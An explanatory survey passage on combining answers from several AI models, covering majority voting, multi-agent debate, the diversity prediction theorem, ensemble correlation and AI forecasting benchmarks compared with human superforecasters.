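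Fortuna and Bertalanič also asked agents for rough numerical estimates, which they averaged on a logarithmic scale. A single agent's estimate was within a factor of ten of the reference value 31.6% of the time, and the average of 30 estimates was that close 33.4% of the time. Averaging cannot remove a bias that a model's samples share on a question, and this shared bias accounted for about 87% of the squared error.

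Votes can also combine different models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The majority was right on 84.3% of them. Four models did better, led by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 90.5%, and Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help. It does help compared with picking one of the 15 models at random, which would give an average score of about 74.6%, roughly ten points below the vote.

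At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and Manrique and colleagues infer from this that the group collectively "knows" the answer. This is weak evidence of knowledge because each question had four options, so at least one of 15 agents guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

When models erred on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of this agreement may be automatic, since a question that only one model missed cannot show any disagreement. Several of the hardest questions depended on a document that the models had not seen, or had an answer such as "none of the above". Supplying the missing document might have helped with the questions that depended on it, but adding more voters would not have.

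### What discussion changes

A vote uses only the agents' conclusions. If one of five agents has found the document that settles a question, it still has only one vote, but in a discussion it can show the document to the others. In multi-agent debate, the agents usually answer separately, revise their answers over a few rounds, and then vote. According to *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), most studies of this method used copies of one model and found that debate improved accuracy. Copies that receive the same prompt have no private documents to share, although they may have reasoned differently.

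Discussion also makes the votes depend on one another. If the agents talk until they all agree, but each is only as accurate as before, the group is right only as often as a single agent. For five independent agents who are each right 60% of the time, group accuracy would fall from 68.3% with an immediate vote to 60% after discussion. The discussion would have to raise each agent's accuracy to 68.3% to match the immediate vote.

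Choi and colleagues argue that discussion alone does not make agents more accurate. In their model, an agent resembles an urn of coloured balls with one colour for each possible answer. It answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back. After each round, it adds one ball for every answer it has seen. Suppose that *a* of its *s* balls have the colour of the right answer, so it is right with probability p = a/s, and that it sees *m* answers from agents whose average probability of being right is also *p*. It can expect to add *mp* balls of the right colour, which makes their expected share

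(a + mp) / (s + m) = (sp + mp) / (s + m) = p.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, and the standard example is a gambler's fortune in a fair game. Chance can raise or lower the agents' accuracy in a particular discussion, but on average their accuracy doesn't change. The condition that the other agents are equally accurate on average holds for identical agents who all see one another's answers.

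The theorem depends on the assumption that an answer always adds one ball, however good or bad the argument for it. It therefore describes discussions in which the quality of the arguments has no effect. Choi and colleagues tested whether real discussions resemble this, using groups of five agents and nine forms of debate.

| Average accuracy on seven sets of questions | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
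| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote among five agents without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Most accurate form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |

Voting scored higher than debate for both models, but Qwen's result depends entirely on arithmetic, where the best debate scored 76% and the vote 99%. On the other six sets, Qwen averaged 73.4% with debate and 73.2% with voting. Llama's vote is still about two points ahead without arithmetic. Debate did better than voting on some tasks, such as professional medicine questions with Qwen, especially when the agents played different roles such as doctor and psychologist. On arithmetic, Qwen's accuracy fell to 67% in longer debates where every agent saw every answer, compared with 81% for a single agent. Such a drop would be unlikely if discussion neither helped nor harmed accuracy, so in this case it probably made the agents worse.

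Several replies to the martingale theorem add something to the model that favours the correct answer. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), agents also report their confidence. If they tend to be more confident when they are correct, correct answers gain influence and expected accuracy rises from round to round. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) derives a similar rise for agents trained to criticise what they read, provided that their criticism favours the right answer. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, treat debate as inference about an underlying concept and prove conditions under which it beats a majority vote. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes their result and Choi and colleagues' as complementary, which seems right. None of these proofs contradicts the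 martingale theorem, because each starts from different assumptions. They don't establish how often real agents recognise the better argument.

### When discussion beats a vote

Suppose a group votes, then talks, then gives a final answer. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, split the change in accuracy into three parts:

gain = H × (share of H recovered) + N × (share of N newly solved) − V × (share of V spoiled).

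Here *V* is the proportion of questions on which the first vote was right, *H* the proportion on which the first vote was wrong but at least one agent was right, and *N* the proportion on which no agent was right. Discussion can recover a right answer that an agent already gave only if *H* is above zero. Even then, it can reduce overall accuracy if correct majorities switch to wrong answers.

In one experiment by Zhao and colleagues, four agents answered 300 questions. The agents were copies of the small model Qwen3 4B with slight random changes to their weights, and the researchers had chosen them to complement one another. The first vote was right on 72.3% of the questions and at least one agent was right on 84%, so *H* was 11.7%. Five rounds of discussion raised the vote's accuracy to 76.3%, but the share of questions that at least one agent got right fell to the same figure, so no correct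 minority was left.

Zhao and colleagues also compared ordinary debate with a vote among 20 samples. With Qwen3 4B, debate averaged 74.8% and the vote 71.6%. With OLMo 3 7B, debate averaged 60.1% and the vote 58.2%. Most of debate's advantage with Qwen comes from 60 questions about morality, on which Qwen scored 50% with debate and 30% with the vote. Without those questions, debate's lead is 0.8 points. OLMo did worse with debate than with the vote on both sets of mathematics problems.

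A control experiment makes it more likely that the discussion itself helped. An AI judge that saw only the agents' first answers was 0.4 points more accurate than a vote. Letting the agents talk for two or three rounds before the judge decided added about two more points.

Accuracy can improve after a discussion for reasons other than the discussion, though. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's study, two rounds of revision raised the accuracy of five-agent groups on grade-school mathematics from 34.1% to 61.9%. The gain was almost the same with one other agent (26.5 points) as with 29 (26.6 points). The original prompt had told the models to answer before reasoning, so revision gave most of them their first chance to think before answering. A single agent that could write five times as much text gained 12.4 points without any discussion. The study did not include agents that revised their answers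 alone, so it can't show how much the other agents contributed.

### Following the crowd

A majority can also lead a discussion to the wrong answer. Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, model an agent that tries to infer which underlying concept a question is about. It starts with odds based on the question itself, then multiplies them by a factor for every answer it reads. Suppose the question favours the right concept by 20 to 1, while each answer based on a misconception favours the wrong one by 2 to 1. Four such answers shift the odds by a factor of 16, so the agent still favours the right concept, but a fifth raises the factor to 32 and the agent switches to the wrong one.

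Estornell and Liu prove that, as the number of similar answers grows, those answers come to outweigh the other answers and the question in shaping an agent's next answer. With identical agents, the chance that another round changes the leading concept falls to zero as the group grows. Average accuracy also falls as more agents share a misconception. These results assume that agents treat every answer as new evidence, although an agent that reasoned well would give much less weight to a mistake repeated by copies of one model. Among other remedies, Estornell and Liu propose passing on only a varied selection of answers to the next round.

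Fortuna and Bertalanič found signs of this in groups of real agents. After two rounds of revision, groups of 30 were less accurate than groups of five for six of the 13 models, more accurate for three and about the same for four. The largest fall was three points. They suggest that when several agents share a wrong intermediate result, the others tend to adopt it, but they did not test this explanation directly.

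Zhao and colleagues measured the influence of other agents more directly. They took discussions in which some agents were right and some wrong, and varied only the messages that one agent received. Three short messages supporting the right answer raised that agent's average accuracy to 65.5%, from 32.5% with messages that supported no answer. OLMo gained 56 and 58 percentage points on the two sets of questions, while Qwen gained only 14 and 4. An agent as easily swayed as OLMo would probably also follow three messages supporting a wrong answer.

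To check whether content mattered, Zhao and colleagues removed the stated answers from correct and incorrect arguments of equal length. Agents favoured the right answer more after reading the correct argument than after reading the incorrect one. The researchers take this as evidence that agents respond to the truth, but an agent that believed everything it read would show the same result, because the incorrect argument would move it towards a wrong answer. A stricter test would measure whether good arguments persuade agents more than bad ones do.

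Most of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of late 2026. Stronger models may judge arguments better, and they may also make fewer mistakes for a discussion to correct.

### Rules that use more than the count

A group can let unreliable agents abstain instead of counting every vote. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026) proves a jury theorem for agents who first answer practice questions with feedback. Each agent uses its record to estimate the probability that its accuracy is above 50%, and votes on the final question only if that probability exceeds a threshold. For example, with 19 practice questions and a threshold of 50%, an agent with no prior view of its own ability votes if it got at least ten questions right.

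In Karge's simulations, half of the agents are right 75% of the time and half 35% of the time. Under the rule just described, 99% of the better agents vote but only 9% of the worse ones, which raises the voters' average competence from 55% to 72%. For 50 agents, the chance of a correct majority rises from about 73% to about 99%. The theorem itself guarantees much less. If agent *i* has competence pᵢ and votes with probability qᵢ, and there are *t* practice questions, the majority is right with probability at least

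1 − exp(−(Σ qᵢ(2pᵢ − 1))² / (2 Σ (t(2pᵢ − 1)² + 4))).

In this example the guarantee is 17%. It approaches 100% as the group grows, as long as average competence stays above one half by a fixed margin and every competent agent has some minimum chance of voting.

The theorem assumes that agents err independently, that each agent's competence is fixed and that the final question resembles the practice questions. An agent decides whether to abstain based on its general record, not its doubts about the current question, so a usually reliable agent will vote on a misleading question as readily as on any other. Copies of one model gain little from the abstention rule because they are all equally competent. Karge has not yet tested the rule on language models.

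Another approach is to look for signs that a particular majority is wrong. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) had three models from different companies discuss 1,754 questions. They split two to one on 686 of them, and the dissenter was right in 25.5% of those cases. *Minority Sentinel* attributes this to correlated errors, but independent voters could produce the same figure. With two possible answers and independent, equally competent voters, only the margin matters, so a two-to-one verdict is no more reliable than a single vote. If each voter is right about 75% of the time, the dissenter will be right in about a quarter of such splits.

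He and colleagues trained a small classifier to decide when to side with the dissenter, using signs such as how many endorsements each side received and whether the dissenter held firm. It overturned 39 wrong verdicts and nine right ones, which raised accuracy by 1.7 points, where the largest possible gain was ten. When GPT-4o judged the same discussions, it corrected 70 wrong verdicts but overturned 94 right ones. The classifier needs past discussions with known answers, and it assumes that the signs will be related to which side is right in the same way in new discussions. He and colleagues also chose its cutoffs using the same results they report, so its gain on new questions would probably be smaller.

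Agents can also predict how the others will answer. Suppose 90% of agents endorse a certain kind of claim when it is true, and 60% endorse it when it is false. Agents who know these rates but are unsure about the claim will predict a share in between, perhaps 75%. If only 60% endorse it, support is lower than predicted and the claim is false, even though most agents endorsed it. In general, the right answer is the one that is more popular than the agents predicted. Prelec, Seung and McCoy named this the "surprisingly popular" answer in 2017.

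This rule can select the correct answer even when only a minority votes for it, but it requires a large group whose members report honestly and know how often others would be misled. Copies of one model may lack that knowledge. If none of them recognises a misconception as common, their predictions about others will be wrong in the same way as their votes.

In *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025), Ai, Pan and colleagues combine language models' answers using more than the vote count. According to He and colleagues, the approach is a weighted vote that draws on patterns of consistency among the agents. Weights estimated from such patterns are useful only if the agents agree and disagree on new questions much as they did before.

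## The diversity prediction theorem

A group whose answers are numbers can average them instead of voting. Suppose that *n* people estimate a quantity whose true value is θ. Let sᵢ be person *i*'s estimate and *c* the mean of all the estimates. The diversity prediction theorem is the identity

(c − θ)² = average of (sᵢ − θ)² − average of (sᵢ − c)².

The left side is the squared error of the group's estimate. On the right are the members' average squared error and their predictive diversity.

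To prove it, write each person's error as (sᵢ − c) + (c − θ), square it and average over the group:

average of (sᵢ − θ)² = average of (sᵢ − c)² + 2(c − θ) × average of (sᵢ − c) + (c − θ)².

Deviations from a mean average to zero, so the middle term vanishes, and rearranging the rest gives the identity. The proof doesn't use probability. Condorcet's theorem assumes that voters are competent and independent, but this identity holds for any numbers, even random ones.

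Suppose three people forecast an event with probabilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and the event happens, which counts as a true value of 1. Their squared errors are 0.36, 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.177. Their mean forecast is 0.633, which has a squared error of 0.134. The difference between these two errors, 0.042 when calculated from unrounded figures, is their predictive diversity. If the event had not happened, the average error would have been 0.443 and the group's error 0.401, and the difference would still have been 0.042. Diversity depends only on the forecasts, so anyone can calculate it in advance, but the average error isn't known until the outcome is.

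### What averaging guarantees

Predictive diversity is an average of squares, so it cannot be negative. The squared error of the group's mean prediction therefore never exceeds the members' average squared error, and is smaller whenever any two members make different predictions. This result is often called the "crowd beats averages law".

The average in the theorem is the average of the members' errors, which can be very different from the error of a typical member. If three forecasters give an event a probability of 1, a fourth gives it 0, and it happens, the mean forecast of 0.75 is worse than three of the four forecasts. The mean can also be much worse than the best member's forecast. In the first example, the forecast of 0.9 had a squared error of 0.01, against 0.134 for the mean.

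The mean forecast can never be more accurate than the best forecaster on a single yes-or-no event, because the truth is 0 or 1 and every forecast lies on the same side of it. Over several events, it can be. Suppose two events both happen, and one forecaster gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, while another gave them 0.4 and 0.9. Each forecaster's average squared error is 0.185. The mean forecast is 0.65 for both events, with a squared error of 0.123. Guesses about a weight can fall on either side of the truth, so their mean can be more accurate than the best guess even on a single question.

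The blog post *Collective Error = Average Individual Error* objects to using the theorem to argue that people should be modest, in the sense of replacing their own opinion with the average one. The theorem does support this for someone who has no idea whether they are better or worse than the rest of the group, since they can expect to make the average error. It doesn't support it for someone with good reason to think they are the one who said 0.9.

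### Can a group add diversity on its own?

Despite the minus sign before diversity, adding disagreement can increase a group's error, because it can raise the average error by more than it raises diversity. If the third forecaster in the first example says 0 instead of 0.9, diversity rises from 0.042 to 0.062, but the average error rises from 0.177 to 0.507, and the group's error more than triples, from 0.134 to 0.444.

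Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, objects to using the identity as an argument for diversity because both terms depend on the same estimates. Changing an estimate generally changes both terms, and the group's error could rise or fall. The average error is an upper limit on the group's error, so reducing it far enough must make the group more accurate, but no amount of diversity guarantees this by itself.

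That is correct, but Romaniega also states, falsely, that any increase in diversity raises the upper limit. If two forecasters both give 0.4 to an event that happens, and one of them switches to 0.9, diversity rises from 0 to 0.063 while the average error falls from 0.36 to 0.185. Diversity can't exceed the average error, though, so a large enough increase in diversity must raise the average error.

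Scott Page named the theorem and did much to popularize it. Slides from one of his talks, published by AGOS (2021), present it to a general audience alongside material on the problem-solving theorem he proved with Hong. In a lecture that Romaniega quotes, Page uses the diversity prediction theorem to explain the "madness of crowds". He argues that a crowd can be badly wrong only if its members' average error is large and their diversity is small, so the madness comes from like-minded people who are all mistaken.

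Romaniega calls this an arithmetic mistake, because a large group error requires only that the average error be much larger than the diversity, and both can be large. That is right for guesses about a weight. If two people guess 2,000 and 3,000 pounds for a 1,200-pound ox, they differ by 1,000 pounds and their mean is 1,300 pounds too high. But Page's explanation works for probabilities in the extreme cases. If the mean forecast is *c*, diversity is at most *c*(1 − *c*), which it reaches when everyone says either 0 or 1. If a group's mean forecast is 0.05 for something that happens, its diversity is at most 0.048. So a crowd that is nearly certain of something false must consist mostly of people who agree.

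The theorem is most useful for comparing groups with the same average error. Suppose the ox weighs 1,200 pounds and the first member of a group guesses 1,250. Two candidates to be the second member guess 1,270 and 1,130, so each is off by 70 pounds.

| Second member's guess | Average squared error | Diversity | Squared error of the mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,270 | 3,700 | 100 | 3,600 |
| 1,130 | 3,700 | 3,600 | 100 |

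The group is off by 60 pounds with the first candidate and by only 10 with the second. It is also more accurate with the second candidate than with someone who repeats the guess of 1,250, even though the second candidate is individually less accurate. Anyone who picks members only by their individual records will miss this.

Page makes the same point with the right caution in *The Diversity Bonus*, which Romaniega also quotes. Page writes that picking the three most accurate students ignores diversity, but that picking the three most diverse "makes even less sense". Page recommends looking for the group whose diversity comes closest to its average error, which is the group with the smallest collective error. Someone with enough past results to do this could compare the groups' collective errors directly, so the identity isn't needed to choose the group, though it explains why that group does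 best. Econlib (2008) similarly defends Page's earlier book *The Difference* against summaries that reduce it to "diversity is good", and points out that individual competence is one of its key conditions.

### Disagreement among neural networks

Machine-learning researchers were using the identity well before Page popularised it. In *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) derived it for groups of neural networks whose outputs can be weighted differently, provided the weights are non-negative and add up to one. They called the diversity term "ambiguity".

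Krogh and Vedelsby were interested in diversity mainly because they could measure it without knowing any correct answers. Since the average error equals the group's error plus the diversity, the average error is at least as large as the diversity. If the networks disagree strongly about an input, at least some of them must be badly wrong about it, so it is a good input to pay someone to label. Krogh and Vedelsby tested this with five networks learning a simple square wave. At each step they drew 800 random inputs and added the one with the most disagreement to the training data. The group learned clearly better than one trained on randomly chosen inputs. Agreement doesn't show that the networks are right, because networks that all make the same mistake also have zero diversity.

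Krogh and Vedelsby wrote that networks should disagree, as long as this does not increase their individual errors. That condition is hard to meet, because they tried to make the networks more varied by withholding different training examples from each, which also left each network with less to learn from. The group's error fell in some set-ups and rose in others.

### Where correlation enters

The identity describes one set of estimates after the fact. To work out how well a certain kind of group will do on average, one has to treat the estimates as random, because they vary from one training run or sampled answer to the next. In 1996 Ueda and Nakano published the corresponding formula for ensembles, which Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, trace back to Harry Markowitz's work on investment portfolios in 1952:

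expected squared error of the mean = (average bias)² + (1/n) × average variance + (1 − 1/n) × average covariance.

A member's bias is its expected estimate minus the truth. Its variance measures how much its estimates scatter around that expected estimate, and the covariance of two members measures how much their estimates tend to deviate from their expected values in the same direction.

Suppose each member has a bias of 3 and a variance of 100, so that one member has an expected squared error of 109. The mean of ten independent members has an error of 9 + 10 = 19. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the covariance is 50 and the error is 9 + 10 + 45 = 64. The last two terms come from the variance formula that gave the effective number of votes. At this correlation, the error stays above 59 however many members join.

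Shared mistakes can appear as bias or as covariance, depending on whether the calculation covers one question or many. If ten samples from one language model answer a single question, the samples are independent and any mistake they share counts as bias. If the calculation covers many questions, and the model guesses too high on some and too low on others, those mistakes cancel out in the bias and appear as covariance instead. Averaging the samples doesn't remove shared mistakes in either case, which is why 30 estimates from one model were barely better than one in Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment.

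The formula also allows a more exact version of Romaniega's objection, which Brown and colleagues had worked out 18 years earlier. They split the average individual error and the diversity as follows:

average individual error = (average bias)² + Ω

diversity = Ω − (variance of the mean).

Ω is the members' average variance plus the spread of their expected estimates. In the example with correlated members, Ω is 100 and the variance of the mean is 55, so the individual error is 109, the diversity is 45 and the group's error is 64. Increasing only Ω raises the individual error and the diversity by the same amount, so the group's error doesn't change.

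Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, found this in practice. Researchers usually train the networks in an ensemble separately. Training them together to minimise the error of their average lets two networks shift in opposite directions. If forecasts of 0.5 and 0.7 become 0.3 and 0.9, the mean is still 0.6, but the diversity rises from 0.01 to 0.09. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, separate training gave more accurate ensembles in all eight comparisons, by 4 to 14 percentage points. Jeffares and colleagues attribute the gap to shifts that cancel out on the training data but don't carry over to new data.

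In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) studied nearly 600 ensembles of image classifiers and found that rewarding disagreement helped small networks but harmed large ones. Large networks are confident and correct about most images, and when every member of an ensemble is already right, they can disagree more only if some of their predictions get worse. In a second comparison of more than 1,000 ensembles, mixing different network designs helped slightly, but using stronger networks helped much more, even though they disagreed less.

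### Scoring estimates in other ways

Averaging helps so much here because squaring penalises large errors heavily. If the penalty is instead the size of the error, the three forecasts of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 have an average error of 0.367 when the event happens. Their mean has the same error, so averaging gains nothing in this case. The mean still can't do worse than the average member, as is true for every convex penalty (one that never grows more slowly as the error gets larger), but the size of the gain now depends on where the truth lies.

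*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) shows that the original identity extends to a family of penalties, the Bregman divergences, if the group combines its estimates by the method that matches the penalty. That method is the ordinary mean for squared error and a normalised geometric mean for the logarithmic penalty, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome.

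The geometric mean of the three forecast probabilities that the event happens is 0.6, and the geometric mean of the three probabilities that it doesn't is 0.288. Rescaling these means to add up to 1 gives a group forecast of 0.675. The table shows how much lower the group's penalty is than the members' average penalty.

| Way of combining | Group forecast | Gain if the event happens | Gain if it does not |
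| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normalised geometric mean | 0.675 | 0.118 | 0.118 |
| Ordinary mean | 0.633 | 0.054 | 0.240 |

With the matching method, the group's gain over its average member is the same whatever happens, so it measures only disagreement. The group also beats its average member with the ordinary mean, but by an amount that depends on the outcome. Wood and colleagues do not claim that the matching method is more accurate, and in this example it does worse than the ordinary mean if the event doesn't happen.

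They also prove that if all the members have the same expected estimate, as repeated samples of one model do, diversity can't exceed their average variance. Averaging can then remove the random part of their errors but none of the bias. In tests on Californian house prices, averaging large groups of decision trees removed nearly all of the variance, and almost all the remaining error was bias. Members of different kinds can do better because their biases may offset each other. If one person's guesses are 50 pounds too high on average and another's are 30 pounds too low, their mean is only 10 pounds too high.

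Heskes (2025) proves in *Bias-variance decompositions* that, among continuous penalties that are zero only for a perfect estimate, only Bregman divergences and rescaled versions of them separate cleanly into bias and variance. So absolute error does not. Right-or-wrong scoring, which is how people usually score votes, doesn't separate cleanly either.

Wood and colleagues prove that for right-or-wrong answers, the benefit of disagreement always depends on which answer is correct, however the group combines its votes. No measure of disagreement can therefore remove the distinction between good diversity, when the majority is right, and bad diversity, when it is wrong.

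When no identity defines the contribution of diversity, the estimate also depends on what the group is compared with. *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (Kim, 2026) cites Krogh and Vedelsby but does not assume that their algebra applies to the accuracy of language models' answers. In one experiment, a model answered 100 questions after seeing candidate answers from two other models. It was 9.3 percentage points more accurate than when it saw one candidate twice, but only 1.0 point more accurate than when it saw one candidate once, and 3.0 points less accurate than when it saw none. The last two differences could be chance. The first comparison alone would make the gain from diversity look large, but much of that difference came from the harm done by repeating an answer.

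## Forecasting by groups of AI models

Forecasters usually answer a yes-or-no question about the future with a probability, and the most common way to grade that forecast is the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

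If an event has probability *q* and the forecaster says *f*, the expected score is

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = q(1 − q) + (f − q)².

The first term comes from luck, so nobody can reduce it. The second is zero only when *f* equals *q*, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists the logarithmic score alongside the Brier score as a common choice. The logarithmic score has the same property but penalizes confident mistakes more. If something happens after a forecaster gave it a 1% chance, the logarithmic penalty is 4.6, nearly seven times the penalty for saying 50%. Under the Brier score, the penalty for saying 1% is only about four times the penalty for saying 50%.

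Because the Brier score is a squared error, the diversity prediction theorem applies to it, and a group's mean forecast never scores worse than its members' average score. The median has no such guarantee. If three forecasters give 10%, 10% and 70% to an event that happens, their average score is 0.57, where lower is better. Their mean forecast scores 0.49 and their median 0.81. But a single extreme forecast can't move the median far, and the forecasting platform Metaculus uses the median to combine its teams' answers to yes-or-no questions. A weighted mean gives some forecasters more influence than others, but choosing good weights requires the forecasters' past results.

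### How AI compares with the best human forecasters

In 2024, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues pooled forecasts from twelve language models in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*. The pooled forecasts were about as accurate as those from a tournament with roughly 900 human participants, but the study used only 31 questions, too few to detect a modest difference.

AI systems took longer to match superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that in 2025 the best model on the benchmark ForecastBench had a Brier score of 0.101, worse than the superforecasters' 0.081. By July 2026 the data no longer showed a clear difference between several AI systems and superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters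 on ForecastBench*. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, pools several models and has another model analyse their reasoning before it settles on a forecast.

Good Judgment, a commercial forecasting firm, replied in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) points to a different weakness. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and entrants see the market's price. No entrant, including the superforecasters, reliably beat that price, so a system can rank well by repeating it.

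Metaculus avoids both problems by having people and bots answer the same new questions in the same season and hiding the people's forecasts from the bots. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy, a team of ten leading bots scored −20.0 against ten professional forecasters in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. In summer 2026 it scored −0.26 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Neither 2026 gap is statistically significant. In spring, nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, yet the two teams were nearly level, which suggests that pooling forecasts improved the bots' accuracy more than the professionals'.

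By late 2026 the best AI systems are about as good as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. They may still be worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a certain party won an election, according to experts who spoke to Alexander (2026) for *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Both humans and AI systems may be weak at forecasting AI progress. Alexander writes that the top forecasters of both kinds have underestimated it every year. His example is the 5% chance they gave in summer 2026 that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by the end of that year. Some experts, however, see no special problem with forecasts of AI progress.

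Adding bots improved a team's score only up to a point. In the summer tournament, the team of ten scored −0.26 and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.5, teams of two to ten scored around −2, and larger teams did worse. Metaculus added bots in order of their ranking, so each added bot had a weaker record than those already on the team. The decline therefore shows that adding weak forecasters lowered the team's score, but it is little evidence of how similar the bots were.

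### Choosing five forecasts

In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for a better way to get five forecasts per question than asking the best model five times. They work at Mantic, a company that builds AI forecasters. Their questions were 113 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus's tournament for bots in the second quarter of 2025, such as whether Discord would announce plans to sell shares to the public before July.

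They compared Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained further on other forecasting questions. They gathered evidence for each question beforehand, put it into fixed prompts and drew three forecasts from each model. With at most three forecasts from any one model, there are 101 ways to divide five forecasts among the five models. Aitchison and colleagues tried all of them. They averaged the forecasts, kept each average between 5% and 95%, and scored it as

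100 × (1 + log₂ p),

where *p* is the probability given to what actually happened. Saying 50% earns 0 points and being certain and right earns 100.

The best team had two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. Aitchison and colleagues measured each member's contribution by comparing this team with the best team without that member.

| Model left out | Points lost per question |
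| --- | --- |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 |
| Specially trained gpt-oss-120b | 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | less than 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | less than 0.1 |

Grok ranked third in individual accuracy but contributed the most because its forecasts were less similar to the other models' forecasts. Suppose a model has an average squared error of 0.20 and its errors average zero. Pooling it with an equally accurate model whose errors correlate with its own at 0.9 reduces the error to 0.19. Pooling it instead with a slightly less accurate model, with an error of 0.21 but a correlation of 0.7, reduces the error to 0.174.

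Those correlations are invented, because Aitchison and colleagues describe the leading models' forecasts as highly correlated but report no coefficients. They measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two forecasts are identical and grows as they differ more. GPT-5 and Kimi were close to Gemini by this measure, while Grok and the specially trained model were further away. Mixing GPT-5 with Gemini gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two, whereas bringing in the specially trained model gained about 2.7.

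Models like GPT-5 and Gemini can still be useful despite their low figures. If one of them is removed, a similar model can make up for it, so removing the whole cluster would probably harm the group's forecasts more.

All these gains are small. A forecaster loses roughly 1.7 points by giving 80% instead of 81% to an event that happens. Aitchison and colleagues also picked the best of 101 teams and measured its lead on the same 113 questions, which favours models that happened to be lucky on them. They treat the ranking of contributions as robust and the exact sizes as indicative, but without confidence intervals it's hard to be sure of the ranking either. The highest-placed open-source bot in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, which came 11th of 173, also included Grok as a "low-correlation" member.

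### Errors that three models share

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured the correlation between models' errors. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all much older than the leading models of late 2026, answered each of 568 Metaculus questions with only a probability. The questions had resolved between 2019 and 2025. Spiro subtracted the outcome (1 or 0) from each forecast to get its error. The three pairs of models had error correlations of 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, an average of 0.77. The models might have seen some of the outcomes in training, so Spiro repeated the calculation without the 154 questions on which all three were right and nearly certain. The average was then 0.78.

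Spiro concludes that the three models are equivalent to about 1.3 independent forecasters. The usual formula for the effective number gives 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77) = 1.18. Spiro's figure of 1.3 is 1/0.77, the upper limit for any number of such models.

However, a correlation of 0.77 is less remarkable than it looks, because both errors in a pair contain the same outcome. Imagine two forecasters who each pick a probability completely at random between 0 and 1, on questions where half of the events happen. The random picks have variance 1/12 and the outcome has variance 1/4, so the correlation between their errors is

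(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75,

although the two have nothing in common.

We can use Spiro's data to estimate roughly how much of the 0.77 correlation comes from unforeseeable luck. The Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.084 on the same questions, so luck presumably contributed at most 0.084 to the variance of the models' errors, which was about 0.16. If the errors had only luck in common, their correlation would be at most about 0.5. The rest probably comes from shared mistakes and from news that the crowd had and the models lacked. Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that comparison is fair only if those figures also include the effect of the shared outcome.

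Spiro also tested whether AI errors had spread to people, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts did move towards the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20. But the forecasts were also moving towards the truth, and after allowing for that, the models' influence was indistinguishable from zero. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated. Spiro also compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after January 2023, when nobody could have consulted the three models whose answers the study used.

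Across five subject areas, the crowd's average errors before ChatGPT's launch correlated with the models' errors at 0.87. Spiro suggests that the models learned human biases from their training text. That is plausible, but five data points are very few, and the correlation for questions resolved after the launch was −0.28.

### Pushing the average away from 50%

Suppose an event starts out as likely as not, and two forecasters each find separate evidence that makes it three times as likely to happen as not. Both say 75%, and so does their average. But someone with both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds, get 9 to 1 and say 90%. Extremising corrects for this by moving the average away from 50%. A common formula replaces the average *p* with

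pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ),

where *a* is greater than 1. With *a* = 2, an average of 75% becomes 90%.

If both forecasters read the same report, they have one piece of evidence between them and 75% is already right. Extremising would count the report twice and raise the expected Brier score from 0.1875 to 0.21. If their evidence partly overlaps, the best value of *a* in this example is between 1 and 2, and a developer would have to estimate it from past questions.

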